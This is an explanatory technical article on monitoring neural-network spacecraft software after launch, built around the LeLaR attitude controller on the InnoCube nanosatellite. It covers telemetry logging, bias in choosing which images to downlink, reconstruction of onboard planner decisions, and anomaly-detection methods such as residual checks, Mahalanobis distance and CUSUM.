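# Monitoring learned spacecraft software after launch with telemetry and ground simulation

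## Learned systems in orbit and why they are watched after launch

A learned onboard system is spacecraft software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Some satellites and space robots now carry such software to turn themselves, interpret camera images or choose what to do next. Monitoring it after launch means comparing the data the spacecraft sends down with what engineers expected, and using simulators on the ground to find out how the software would behave in conditions nobody tried before the flight. Sometimes the findings weaken the evidence gathered before launch, and engineers have to test again or change the software.

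Training and operation are usually separate stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are thousands of numbers, until the outputs score well on labelled examples or in a simulator. The weights then stay fixed while the spacecraft runs the network. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes networks for spacecraft control as typically static and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs. This makes it easier to reconstruct a flight later. However, engineers cannot find the rule behind a command by reading the weights, as they could by reading a hand-written controller.

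### Steering, seeing and choosing

A spacecraft's attitude is the direction in which it points. Closed-loop control keeps the attitude correct. The European Space Agency's page *Control Systems* describes this as a cycle in which sensors measure the attitude, a computer adjusts the actuators to reduce the error, and the sensors measure again. A neural network can replace the computer program in that cycle. Because each command changes the next input, a small mistake can grow over many cycles, and testing one command in isolation reveals little about the whole manoeuvre.

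Other networks classify images. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) explains that satellites normally send large batches of pictures to the ground for sorting, and describes one that identified what was in its pictures itself. A wrong label there loses some data, but an error is more serious when the label is used to steer something. Rowen and Chung (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, used a network that marks out objects in thermal images to keep a small satellite pointed at the Moon, so a misread image moves the spacecraft.

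Software can also choose tasks. *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) cites a Mars rover that picks its own laser targets with 93 percent accuracy. The rover shows that software can do this job, but it isn't evidence that a neural network has done it. Mistakes in choosing tasks are harder to spot in the data because a spacecraft can carry out a badly chosen task perfectly.

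### LeLaR, a network that turns a satellite

The running example here is LeLaR, a German abbreviation for "in-orbit demonstrator for learning attitude control". Researchers at the University of Würzburg trained its neural network to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg nanosatellite the university developed with Technische Universität Berlin. A SpaceX rocket launched InnoCube on 14 January 2025, according to the University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026). The project began after the satellite's design was complete, so the network had to work with the sensors and motors already chosen.

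InnoCube turns mainly by means of three reaction wheels, small flywheels mounted at right angles to each other. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. Coils known as magnetorquers push more weakly against the Earth's magnetic field. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, set out what passes through the network. Once a second it receives 39 numbers. They describe the gap between the current and the desired attitude, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, most of them for the present second and the one before, together with the last wheel command. Out come three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each wheel, and the software multiplies each by the largest torque the wheel can give:

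torque = network output × 2 millinewton-metres

An output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a requested torque of 1 millinewton-metre. Applying that torque for one second changes InnoCube's rotation rate by about 1.3 degrees per second around either of the two axes with the larger moment of inertia (resistance to turning), 0.0428 kg·m².

The network is tiny by current AI standards. It has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units and 3 outputs, for a total of roughly 11,000 weights. InnoCube's 40 MHz microcontroller runs it in about 38 milliseconds.

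The team trained the network entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. A program let the network try wheel commands on a simulated satellite, scored the outcome, and shifted the network's weights towards commands that scored better. The scoring rewarded approaching the target attitude and penalised rotating fast.

The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) reports that the first turn in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, between 11:40 and 11:49 Central European Time. Those nine minutes were a pass, the period in which a ground station can communicate with a satellite. InnoCube's passes last about 12 minutes at most. The network took 114 seconds to bring all three axes within 1 degree of the target. InnoCube has no star tracker, so its software estimated attitude by adding up gyroscope readings from an assumed starting point. The 1-degree error is therefore relative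 to the satellite's own gyroscope-based estimate, which was not confirmed by any outside reference.

### Ranges and guards

The training range of a condition is the span over which engineers varied it in simulation during training. For the version of LeLaR that flew most of the later turns, the team varied the starting rotation rate between −5 and +5 degrees per second on each axis, and the moments of inertia by up to 15 percent in either direction. These limits matter because neural networks, as Djebko and colleagues note, tend to do well between the cases they were trained on and fail beyond them. Flight conditions can fall outside the training range. On 13 December 2025, one turn began at 6.16 degrees per second about one axis. The network still settled within 58 seconds, though this was a mild departure from training, since faster rotation could also arise midway through a practice turn.

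InnoCube carries a safety cage to limit the damage if a network fails. The cage is conventional software that runs in parallel with the control loop, checks a learned component against fixed limits, and disables or overrides it when it exceeds one. If the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the cage would have switched the network off and left the satellite idle, with no commands to the motors, until an operator reset it. The limit is there because fast rotation strains the flexible antennas, degrades communication and disrupts the tracking of the Sun. Idling is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles, but it would not be safe for a spacecraft in the middle of docking.

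The cage never intervened in the reported experiments. This is a good sign for the network, but it also means those flights did not test how the cage responds when the network misbehaves.

A more cautious arrangement is shadow mode, in which the software runs on live data and records what it would have done but cannot act. *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) recommends starting this way. Shadow mode protects the spacecraft but gives weaker evidence about a controller, because another program is steering and the network is never tested on the results of its own commands.

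### Why testing before launch is incomplete

Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its stated requirements. Spacecraft verification developed around rule-based software. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the traditional methods mostly establish that code runs correctly on the flight computer, often using pre-recorded data as input. Recorded data doesn't change in response to commands, so these tests can't show how a controller's commands affect the inputs it receives next. They propose testing the network in a closed loop, first with a simulator, then with the flight processor, and then with real hardware. This is clearly better than the traditional methods, but it still leaves gaps.

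Testing can cover only a small fraction of the conditions a learned controller might meet. Nine of the quantities that the Würzburg team varied were the moment of inertia, the starting rotation rate and the error in compensating for the satellite's own magnetism, each on three axes. Ten values of each make a billion combinations, even without varying the orbit, the sensor noise or the direction of the turn. LeLaR's last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps in episodes of 100 steps, which comes to ten million practice turns, or 1 percent of that number of combinations. Mathematical proof could in principle cover whole ranges of conditions at once, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that proof methods for neural networks still handle only small problems over short periods.

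The simulator also differs from the spacecraft. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after power-on, and the training simulator did not model this delay. Running more simulated turns would not have exposed it, because the simulated wheels always responded at once.

Shortly after InnoCube reached orbit, and before the network first turned the satellite, the safety limits became tighter. The network had trained with no limit on rotation rate, but a rate of 20 degrees per second would now shut it down. It had trained with wheel speeds of up to 16,400 revolutions per minute, but even after a later relaxation, operators allowed only 1,500 on two axes and 700 on the third. The permitted torque fell to about 30 percent of the original figure. These changes made any test result that relied on the old limits out of date, even though the software was not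 at fault. The team retrained the network under the new limits.

Hardware also changes, through wear and radiation. Cosmic radiation can flip single bits in a computer's memory and corrupt data without setting off standard monitoring tools, according to ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026), which describes a satellite that tests AI chips. A flipped bit in a network's stored weight could slightly change the network's behaviour without producing an error message.

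Engineers usually can't replace a sticky wheel in orbit, with exceptions such as robots inside the International Space Station, but operators can still send up new software. LeLaR's network is a file of about 105 kilobytes, and InnoCube can store several and switch between them on command. When hardware develops a fault, the software therefore often has to compensate, and someone has to work out from the data whether it can.

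Djebko and colleagues partly disagree, holding that tuning a simulator after launch is often infeasible and that a well-trained controller should cope with surprises unaided. To demonstrate this, they deliberately left the wheel faults out of their simulator. The network still met its 1-degree target in the turns they report, which supports training over wide ranges. But they know it did because they examined the telemetry. Their argument is much more about how often a team must correct its models after launch than about whether it should monitor telemetry.

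### The steps of monitoring

Anderson and Simske propose that ground teams monitor the AI's performance through telemetry, run additional simulations when they find an untested combination of parameters, test every update, and archive old versions in case they need to restore one. Their slides don't document any mission that worked this way. The sequence below adds the steps that such a procedure needs in practice.

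1. **Record.** The spacecraft stores telemetry, the measurements and status data that it records about itself. For a learned system the useful record includes the network's inputs and outputs.
2. **Send down.** The spacecraft transmits the data during a pass. This is the downlink; the uplink carries commands and new software the other way.
3. **Compare.** Engineers subtract what a model predicted from what the spacecraft measured. If the model gives a rotation of 4 degrees per second and the gyroscope reports 6, the difference, or residual, is 2. Behaviour that departs from what they expected is an anomaly, harmful or not.
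4. **Repeat in simulation.** In a replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs to a ground copy of the network and check that it gives the recorded outputs. In a re-simulation they start a simulator from the recorded flight conditions and let the network and the simulated spacecraft act on each other.
5. **Simulate new conditions.** They vary the circumstances around the event, including combinations that neither the tests nor the flight covered.
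6. **Decide.** They judge whether the earlier evidence still holds or whether the system needs re-verification, a repeat of all or part of the original verification.
7. **Change and check.** If they alter the network, its limits or its surroundings, they test the new version on the ground, send it up and begin recording again.

The LeLaR team carried out much of this sequence. It collected and published telemetry, used it to diagnose the wheel faults, and re-simulated two series of turns, 13 in all, from the real turns' starting attitudes and rotation rates. It also retrained the network and flew the new version, but a change in safety limits, rather than an anomaly, prompted the retraining. No public record shows the full sequence on InnoCube, from an odd reading to a formal decision on re-verification.

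### How few have flown

Trained networks that control a spacecraft's motion remain rare in late 2026. *PINGU* (2026), a paper on a laboratory testbed, notes that researchers have tackled a broad range of control problems in simulation but far fewer on hardware, mostly on the ground. An earlier European attempt, on the OPS-SAT satellite, never closed the loop in orbit. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) cites InnoCube and learned software on Astrobee, a free-flying robot, as flight evidence. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe steering Astrobee with a neural network aboard the space station in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July that its network had controlled a satellite's orientation, and SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate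 On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports a flight of the Hivemind "AI pilot". With the Moon-tracking satellite, that makes about half a dozen public demonstrations, most of them short experiments, which is too few to say how often such controllers fail.

Larger AI models have also reached orbit this autumn, as computing payloads that do not steer the spacecraft. In one test, the Chinese satellite Libra spent 45 minutes and 33 seconds adjusting all the weights of an AI model in space, according to the Russian-language report *Китайский спутник провёл полноценное обучение ИИ-модели на орбите* (2026). Rowen and Chung had likewise trained their image network on board. A ground copy of a network is useful only while it matches the one in flight. Training in orbit makes the two differ unless the new weights are sent to the ground, and it shortens or removes testing before the changed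 network acts. Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to depend heavily on onboard monitors in that case, and their framework does not cover the verification of continuous learning in orbit.

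## What the spacecraft records and sends to the ground

To explain a command that a network gave in orbit, engineers need a matching copy of the network on the ground and records of its inputs, its outputs, and what the rest of the spacecraft did with those outputs. For a controller such as LeLaR, these records fall into seven kinds.

| Record | What engineers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Network inputs | Whether the network responded badly to good data or sensibly to a faulty sensor |
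| Network outputs | Whether an odd command came from the network or from software that altered its output |
| Network version | Which set of weights to run on the ground |
| Active limits | Whether a command stopped rising because of the network or because of a limit |
| Monitor status | Whether zero commands mean that the satellite reached its target or that the safety cage switched the network off |
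| Actuator response | Whether the network gave the wrong command or a motor failed to carry out the right one |
| Exact times | Whether a reading came before a command or resulted from it |

Engineers need a record of how each reaction wheel responded as well as what it was commanded to do. Djebko and colleagues describe a turn by InnoCube on 8 December 2025 in which the network twice commanded torque from one wheel. The wheel did not react for several seconds, and then its measured speed jumped. The turn took 132 seconds to settle. An engineer with only the attitude data could easily have blamed the network.

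A week later, during a wheel test, the measured speed of another wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the satellite's attitude did not change. A real jump would have changed the satellite's rotation visibly. The size of the change follows from the moments of inertia of the wheel (5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m²) and of the satellite about that axis (0.00985 kg·m²):

change in rotation rate = 185 rpm × 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.00985 ≈ 1.07 rpm ≈ 6.4 degrees per second

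The jump did not match what the satellite did, so it was a measurement error. During a turn, such an error would also reach the network, because 15 of its 39 inputs depend on wheel speeds, directly or through quantities calculated from them.

Limits can turn very different network outputs into the same wheel command. On InnoCube, a network output of 1 requests 2 millinewton-metres, but the later torque limit of 100 rpm per second corresponds to about 0.6. With that scaling, every output above about 0.3 produces the same command, so someone who has only the command can't tell a moderate request from an extreme one. Operators can also change the limits by radio, so the same network may behave differently from one week to the next.

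The network version is easy to record on InnoCube, where each network is a separate file. Recording it takes more care on Persistence, a small satellite on which the Canadian company Mission Control runs image networks. Its operators save uplink capacity by sending patch files that contain only the changed parts of the weights (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*). The network on board therefore depends on which patches the satellite has received and applied. A checksum calculated from the weights in orbit would let the ground team confirm that its copy matches.

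### LeLaR's data budget

A full record of LeLaR's 39 inputs and 3 outputs per second is small. At 4 bytes per number, a common size for such values, the total for the longest permitted experiment, 15 minutes, is:

(39 + 3) × 4 bytes = 168 bytes per second

168 × 900 seconds = 151,200 bytes, or about 151 kB

The log can be smaller because much of the input is redundant. Nineteen of the 39 inputs describe the previous second, so a log that covers every second already holds them. Software on the ground can calculate another four, which combine the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, from other inputs. That leaves 16 inputs and 3 outputs, or 76 bytes per second and about 68 kB for the whole experiment. However, the 19 repeated inputs include the previous wheel command, which differs from the network's previous output if a limit altered it. Logging the network's output and the command the wheel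 received separately would preserve both values.

The Würzburg team's published telemetry contains less than this. It has one sample every two seconds, while the network gave a command every second, so it omits every other control step. The paper does not discuss replay, but the sampling rate implies that an exact replay from this data is impossible. Even at a sampled second, the network used 19 numbers from the second before, which is missing. Engineers could estimate the missing attitude and rotation from the samples on either side, but estimates of the wheel commands would be much less reliable because those can change abruptly.

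The sampling rate also makes the timing less precise. A command may fall between two telemetry samples, so Djebko and colleagues date the start of each turn to the last sample before the command becomes visible. A settling time of 58 seconds could therefore be off by about 2 seconds. This hardly affects their main results, which concern how steadily the satellite pointed after settling.

Contact time limited the experiments more visibly than data volume did. Sending the full 151 kB during a 12-minute pass would take an average of 1,680 bits per second on top of the satellite's other traffic, and sending the smaller log would take 760. But in the first weeks of testing, InnoCube could not carry out a stored list of commands, so operators had to direct each turn live. This ruled out a planned test of slowing the wheels with the magnetorquers, because the test needed more than 2,000 seconds,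 nearly three times the length of the longest pass.

Experiments could last up to 15 minutes once the satellite could run them unattended. That is longer than any pass, so operators cannot watch a full-length run live, and the satellite has to store at least three minutes of it for later. To make the live parts easier to follow, the team redefined the coordinates before each turn so that the target attitude was always the same four numbers, (1, 0, 0, 0). Operators could then see from the raw figures on a dashboard whether the satellite was approaching the target.

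### Choosing which images to send

Image networks have much larger inputs. The network that Mission Control prepared for Persistence before launch sorts tiles of 256 by 256 pixels into eleven classes, such as water and urban land. With one byte for each of three colours, an uncompressed tile takes 196,608 bytes, more than LeLaR's full log for 15 minutes. The network's eleven scores for the tile take only 44 bytes, at 4 bytes each. Satellites therefore can't routinely send every input, and each way of choosing what to send gives a skewed picture of the network's performance.

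Random sampling doesn't favour any kind of image, but it often misses rare ones. If one image in 1,000 shows a fire, a random sample of 100 has a 90 percent chance of containing no fire. Sampling at a fixed interval is simpler to program, but if the interval matches the satellite's orbital period, the images will keep showing the same latitudes.

Engineers can also use the network's confidence scores to pick images for people to check, usually those with low scores. This is a good way to find cases near the border between two classes. But a team that checks only low-scoring images will miss wrong labels with high scores, which can occur when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

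Summaries, such as the number of images with each label per orbit, take up almost no space, but different causes can produce the same change in them. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, describe a satellite that looks for disasters and starts to report more high-scoring images. There may be more disasters, or the network may have begun to overrate ordinary scenes.

With event-triggered recording, the computer saves detailed data only when a value crosses a threshold, such as a rotation rate above 10 degrees per second. This suits problems that engineers expect, but it gives them little detailed data from normal operation for comparison and none on failures that don't cross the threshold. The cause of a problem may also come before the trigger, so the computer has to continuously hold recent data in memory and save it when the trigger fires. For LeLaR, this would take little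 memory, since a minute of full data is about 10 kB.

The bias is worst when the network itself decides which images reach the ground. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images, of which 20 show a fire, and can send down 100. The network ranks 12 of the fires in its top 100 and rejects the other 8. People on the ground will find the 12 fires and perhaps some false alarms, but nothing in the images they receive reveals the 8 that the network missed. Retraining on those 100 images won't help much, because they leave out the fires the network needs to learn to recognize. Geng and colleagues call this a self-blinding loop.

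One proposal is for the satellite to keep a protected onboard store of images chosen without regard to the network's scores. It could send them only when the link and contact schedule allowed. Suppose ten of the 100 downlink places in the example went to such images, drawn at random from the 910 left over. The chance of including a missed fire would be about one in twelve, so the team might wait through a dozen batches to find the first, but without such a sample they would never find one. Under the proposal, the satellite also samples and protects more images as soon as the network's behaviour looks doubtful, before anyone has confirmed a fault, because it can't recover deleted images.

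In a test on xBD, a collection of disaster images, the scheme delivered 14.3 percent more of the important images than a simpler rule-based scheme when only 10 percent of the data could be sent. The scheme has not flown on a satellite, and the test does not show how large the gain would be with a real camera and real gaps in contact.

### Mission Control's results from orbit

In August 2023, Mission Control ran SmartCam, an image classifier from the European Space Agency, on the agency's OPS-SAT satellite. SmartCam labels each picture "Earth", "Edge" (the edge of space) or "Bad", and the label helps decide which pictures the satellite sends first. The experiment tested whether SmartCam would give the same results with part of its arithmetic moved to a reprogrammable chip. OPS-SAT took 100 new pictures and processed each one both ways.

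The labels agreed on all 100 (Chavier, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2023, *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Capabilities by Hybridizing a Neural Network on a Satellite*). However, the average loss, which measures how far the scores were from the correct answers, was 0.201807 one way and 0.201811 the other. The calculations therefore differed slightly, which would not have been visible from the labels alone. The difference did no harm, but engineers who want to know whether a ground copy matches the network in flight should ask for the scores.

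The paper also reports an accuracy of 98 percent, but a sensitivity of only 0.55. Sensitivity is the share of pictures of a given kind that the network labels correctly. The reported precision is 0.98 and the F1 score is 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it should be about 0.70 if all the figures were averaged the same way. A likely explanation is that the sensitivity is an average over the three labels and that SmartCam did badly on labels with very few pictures. If so, 100 pictures were enough to compare the two versions but too few to judge the rarer labels. Chavier and colleagues print some of the pictures but do not report how many of the 100 reached the ground.

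Mission Control designed Persistence, which launched in June 2025, to send down both images and data about the network's outputs. The company's staff can then label the images, measure the network's accuracy and retrain it. They can also calculate a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a label and can't be made from the network's scores alone. When Bonham-Carter and colleagues calculated saliency maps for a tile of water before launch, the maps for "water" and "urban" highlighted opposite areas, as they should.

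Heydrich, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Canadian wildfire technology through onboard processing and on the ground collaboration*, report that Persistence has since detected a series of smoke plumes and gathered data for retraining. The company badly needed such data because before launch it had labelled only 136 wildfire images from one instrument and 33 from another, and neither instrument was the camera on Persistence. Joukhadar (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT*, notes that an earlier payload also sent selected images to Earth for retraining, then describes a model that adapted on the satellite itself.

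### Reconstructing a planner's decisions

Planners produce much less data than cameras, but their decisions can be harder to follow. An onboard planner receives goals from the ground and decides which tasks to carry out and when, so operators do not know the sequence in advance. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has developed tools to reconstruct such decisions from telemetry. Its studies used MEXEC, a planner that flew on the small satellite ASTERIA. MEXEC is conventional software with explicit priorities and constraints, not a learned planner, but it provides a precedent for them.

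*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano) reconstructs what a spacecraft did from three sources. Event records mark when each task started, ended or moved to a new stage. Telemetry channels give measured values such as battery charge. Models describe how each task should change the spacecraft's condition. The reconstruction lists two results for every task. If a vibrating spacecraft takes three blurry pictures, the task result is a success because the software completed every step, but the overall result is a failure because the pictures are useless. A similar distinction would help with a neural network, which can produce valid commands throughout a manoeuvre without achieving the manoeuvre's purpose.

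Where telemetry is sparse, the JPL tool fills the gaps with a Kalman filter, a method that weighs a model's prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each one is. Suppose the model predicts a battery charge of 60 watt-hours, give or take 4, and a sensor reads 56, give or take 2. The filter moves the estimate towards the sensor by a fraction of the difference:

fraction = 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.8

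estimate = 60 + 0.8 × (56 − 60) = 56.8 watt-hours

If the reading never arrives, the estimate stays at 60 and its uncertainty grows until the next reading. The filter uses the same models as the planner, which saves engineers a lot of work, but an error in a model can then affect both the decision and the reconstruction of it. Engineers should therefore keep estimated values clearly separate from measured ones.

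*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two displays that present the results. Plan Reconstruction shows what the spacecraft planned, what it did, and how its power and other resources changed, and lets operators play back how the plan evolved. To explain the planner's choices, Downlink Inspector shows a given task's priority, its place in the order in which the planner scheduled tasks, and the periods in which timing, earlier tasks and resources would have allowed it. In one example, a spacecraft skips further observations of a plume and collects magnetic data instead because it has filled the storage set aside for images.

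JPL had scientists and operators try its tools in a simulated mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Verma, Ingham and colleagues (2022) report in *Operations for Autonomy* that eight people worked through two flybys of Triton in two full sessions of downlink analysis. The designers included competing goals and instruments that could not operate together, so that some of the planner's choices would look strange. They also added several onboard anomalies for the participants to investigate. Verma and colleagues conclude that the tools supported the necessary work and helped users gain trust in the planner.

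This is encouraging, but it comes from the team that built the tools. Their summary doesn't report how many anomalies participants found or missed, or compare them with people working without the tools. Greater trust is useful only if the planner is reliable, and the study did not measure whether participants became better at recognising its mistakes.

Rossi and colleagues at JPL later described operators' needs in more detail. Once operators have reconstructed the sequence of events, they can do much of their usual analysis, such as checking the health of a subsystem, as before. But they also need a good understanding of the planner and of what the people who set its goals intended. The team therefore recommends an "autonomy engineer" who helps prepare the goals and analyse the results. It also found that "why" means different things to people in different roles, so a power engineer and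 a scientist may want different explanations of the same skipped observation.

A learned planner would be harder to explain in this way. Downlink Inspector can display a reason because MEXEC works with explicit constraints, which a neural network lacks. The closest substitute would be a record of the available options, the score the network gave each one, and its inputs at the time. The spacecraft would have to save these when it makes the choice, so someone has to request them while the flight software is still being written. JPL's team found the same need even with a conventional planner, and it advises the developers of flight software and ground tools to work closely together to identify new telemetry.

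## Finding departures from expected behaviour

Engineers can check telemetry on the ground in four main ways: comparing a value with a fixed limit, comparing it with a prediction, measuring how far the network's inputs lie from its training data, and adding up small errors to find a slow drift. Software on the spacecraft can run the same checks, and it has to if a fault could do damage between ground contacts.

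### Fixed limits

A limit check compares one measured value with a number that engineers chose in advance and returns a yes or a no. According to Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, the usual automatic system in control rooms raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range or matches a known fault pattern. Engineers usually find more complicated anomalies by hand.

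Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss weaker events. *The Module for Event Driven Operations on Spacecraft (MEDOS)* (Barrie, Bengtson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from NASA's MMS2 spacecraft, where a conventional detector recognises the Earth's radiation belts from counts of energetic particles. The team used a low threshold on two orbits in March 2025. On a third orbit they used one ten times as high, and the detector skipped the weaker of the two belt crossings. They wanted to be able to ignore the weaker part because a spacecraft could probably operate safely there. In a fault monitor, however, a threshold set too high would leave mild faults unreported.

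### LeLaR's safety cage

Before the flights, the Würzburg team listed the ways attitude control could fail and how serious each failure would be. The main danger was fast rotation. A faulty controller could spin the satellite up with its wheels, the magnetorquers could push the wrong way for a long time, or the wheels could lose power while still turning and pass their momentum to the satellite.

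The safety cage caps wheel speed (1,500 rpm for two wheels, 700 rpm for the third) and torque (100 rpm per second for each). A separate monitor reads all the attitude-control telemetry. If a value passes its limit (20 degrees per second for rotation), the monitor disables the network and leaves the satellite idle. After a set time the wheels switch off to save power, and an operator then has to reset and reconfigure the system.

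The wheel limits also restrict how fast the satellite can rotate. If satellite and wheel both start at rest, the fastest rotation that a wheel can cause is:

rotation rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia ÷ satellite's moment of inertia

First axis: 1,500 rpm × 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.0428 ≈ 2 rpm ≈ 12 degrees per second

Third axis: 700 rpm × 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.00985 ≈ 4 rpm ≈ 24 degrees per second

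At the wheels' full speed of 16,400 rpm, the first figure would be about 131 degrees per second, so the limits greatly reduce the possible rotation rate. They still allow more than 20 degrees per second on the third axis, which is why the direct check on rotation matters.

Djebko and colleagues report 16 turns under the network's control and no intervention by the cage. That is weak evidence that the network works well, partly because 16 is a small number. Suppose the network would break a limit in 17 percent of turns like these. A run of 16 turns without an intervention would still happen about one time in twenty:

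(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

The limits were also well outside normal behaviour. On the operators' advice, the last round of training penalised rotation above 10 degrees per second, so the network could have turned the satellite almost twice as fast as intended without triggering the cage. None of the limits covered where the satellite pointed, so a network that gave no commands would probably have stayed within them while missing every target.

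### Residuals against a prediction

A residual check calculates the difference between a measured value and a model's prediction for the same moment. Engineers often divide this difference, called the residual, by its standard deviation in normal operation, so that a result of 3 means three standard deviations for both a wheel and a battery. The check typically fails because the model is inaccurate, which produces large residuals on a healthy spacecraft.

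A feedback controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, because it receives the remaining error every second and keeps issuing commands until the error is gone. LeLaR did this for InnoCube's wheels, which could take up to about 20 seconds after power-on to respond to commands. In the turn of 13 December 2025, the third wheel responded first, then the second, then the first, and the network still reached its target. An engineer who checked only the final attitude would have missed the delays, although turns in orbit generally took longer than in simulation.

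Comparing the commanded and measured wheel speeds would have shown the fault directly. If the network commands an acceleration of 50 rpm per second for four seconds, the wheel should gain 200 rpm, so a wheel that stays still gives a residual of 200 rpm. The threshold can't be very low, though, because measured speeds on InnoCube sometimes jump by more than 150 rpm when a wheel turns slowly.

Such jumps can also trigger a limit monitor. On 15 December, the third wheel's sensor reported the false jump of about 185 rpm, which did not affect the satellite's attitude. The limit for that wheel was 700 rpm by then, up from an initial 500 rpm. Under the original limit, the same jump from a true speed of 330 rpm would have given a reading of 515 rpm and could have shut down a healthy network.

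Engineers can separate these cases by comparing three records:

| Torque command | Measured wheel speed | Satellite's rotation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No change | No change | The wheel did not respond |
| Yes | No change | Changes as predicted | The speed sensor missed the wheel's motion |
| No | Jumps | No change | The speed sensor reported a false jump |
| No | No change | Changes | An outside force turned the satellite, or the gyroscope is wrong |

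Early in its mission, the InnoCube satellite turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. To measure the effect, the team calculated the torque that would explain the recorded rotation and subtracted the torque that an assumed magnetism would cause. Software then adjusted the assumed magnetism and the gyroscope's error to minimise the squared residuals. The estimated magnetism along one axis was 0.459 ampere-square metres, more than the roughly 0.35 that a single magnetorquer can cancel. The method also found a gyroscope error of 0.761 degrees per second on another axis, which, if uncorrected, would have put the attitude estimate off by about 46 degrees after one minute.

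As a check, the team switched on the magnetorquers one at a time and repeated the calculation. This gave strengths of 0.31 to 0.39, close to what the hardware should produce. This is the best flight example of residual analysis in the LeLaR work, though it examined the satellite's physics, not the network's decisions.

A monitor that reacts too quickly to residuals can stop a controller that would have recovered. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a controller that learns to cope with faulty actuators. A protective system that stayed in safe mode once triggered could suppress even a capable controller. When the monitor gave the controller time to adapt and set a deadline for recovery, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the monitor still caught the controller's failures to recover. LeLaR's cage also stays in idle until someone resets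 it. If it had tripped whenever a wheel failed to respond to commands for five seconds, it would probably have stopped turns that the network went on to complete.

### Distance from the training data

Every measurement can be within its limits while the combination is unlike anything in the network's training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of inputs is:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

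Here x is the list of current inputs and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how closely each pair varies together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. The result is a single number, which engineers compare with a threshold.

LeLaR's network receives the rotation rate for the present second and for the one before, and the two are usually similar. Suppose their correlation in training was 0.9. For two inputs a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes:

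D² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × a × b + b²) ÷ (1 − 0.9²)

If both rotation rates are 2 standard deviations above average, the Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is 2 above and the other is 2 below, D is about 8.9. A limit check on each input would treat these two cases alike, but the second means that the satellite reversed its rotation within a second or that a sensor failed.

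The method assumes that the training data form a single rounded cloud, dense in the middle and thin at the edges, but the starting rotation rates in LeLaR's training were spread evenly from −5 to +5 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The turn on 13 December began at 6.16 degrees per second, outside the training range, yet its distance on this input alone would have been only 2.1. Engineers therefore also need to compare inputs with the ends of their training ranges, which would have caught this turn.

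A large distance also doesn't prove that the network will fail. It shows that training offers little evidence either way.

Images need a different method because the covariance matrix for the 196,608 values in one of Persistence's image tiles would have nearly 39 billion entries. Engineers can instead calculate the distance using a few hundred values from inside the network, usually from one of its last layers. This takes much less computation, but the check can't detect anything unusual that the earlier layers have discarded.

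### Slow drift

A wheel with gradually increasing friction may never produce a residual large enough to stand out. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small residuals that point in the same direction:

new S = max(0, old S + r − k)

The input r is the latest residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from adding up. The sum S starts at 0 and can't fall below it. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum with the signs reversed catches drift in the other direction.

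With an allowance of k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 5, residuals of 1.2, 0.7, 1.5, 1.0, 1.3, 0.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations raise the cumulative sum to 0.7, 0.9, 1.9, 2.4, 3.2, 3.5, 4.4, 5.0 and 6.1, so the alarm comes at the ninth reading. A limit of 3 standard deviations on each reading would have missed the drift, because the largest residual is only 1.6.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent, a threshold of 5 gives one false alarm in about 930 readings, or roughly every 15 minutes at one reading per second. It detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings. A threshold of 10 is better for slow wear, because it reduces false alarms to about one every 39 hours and only doubles the delay, to about 20 readings.

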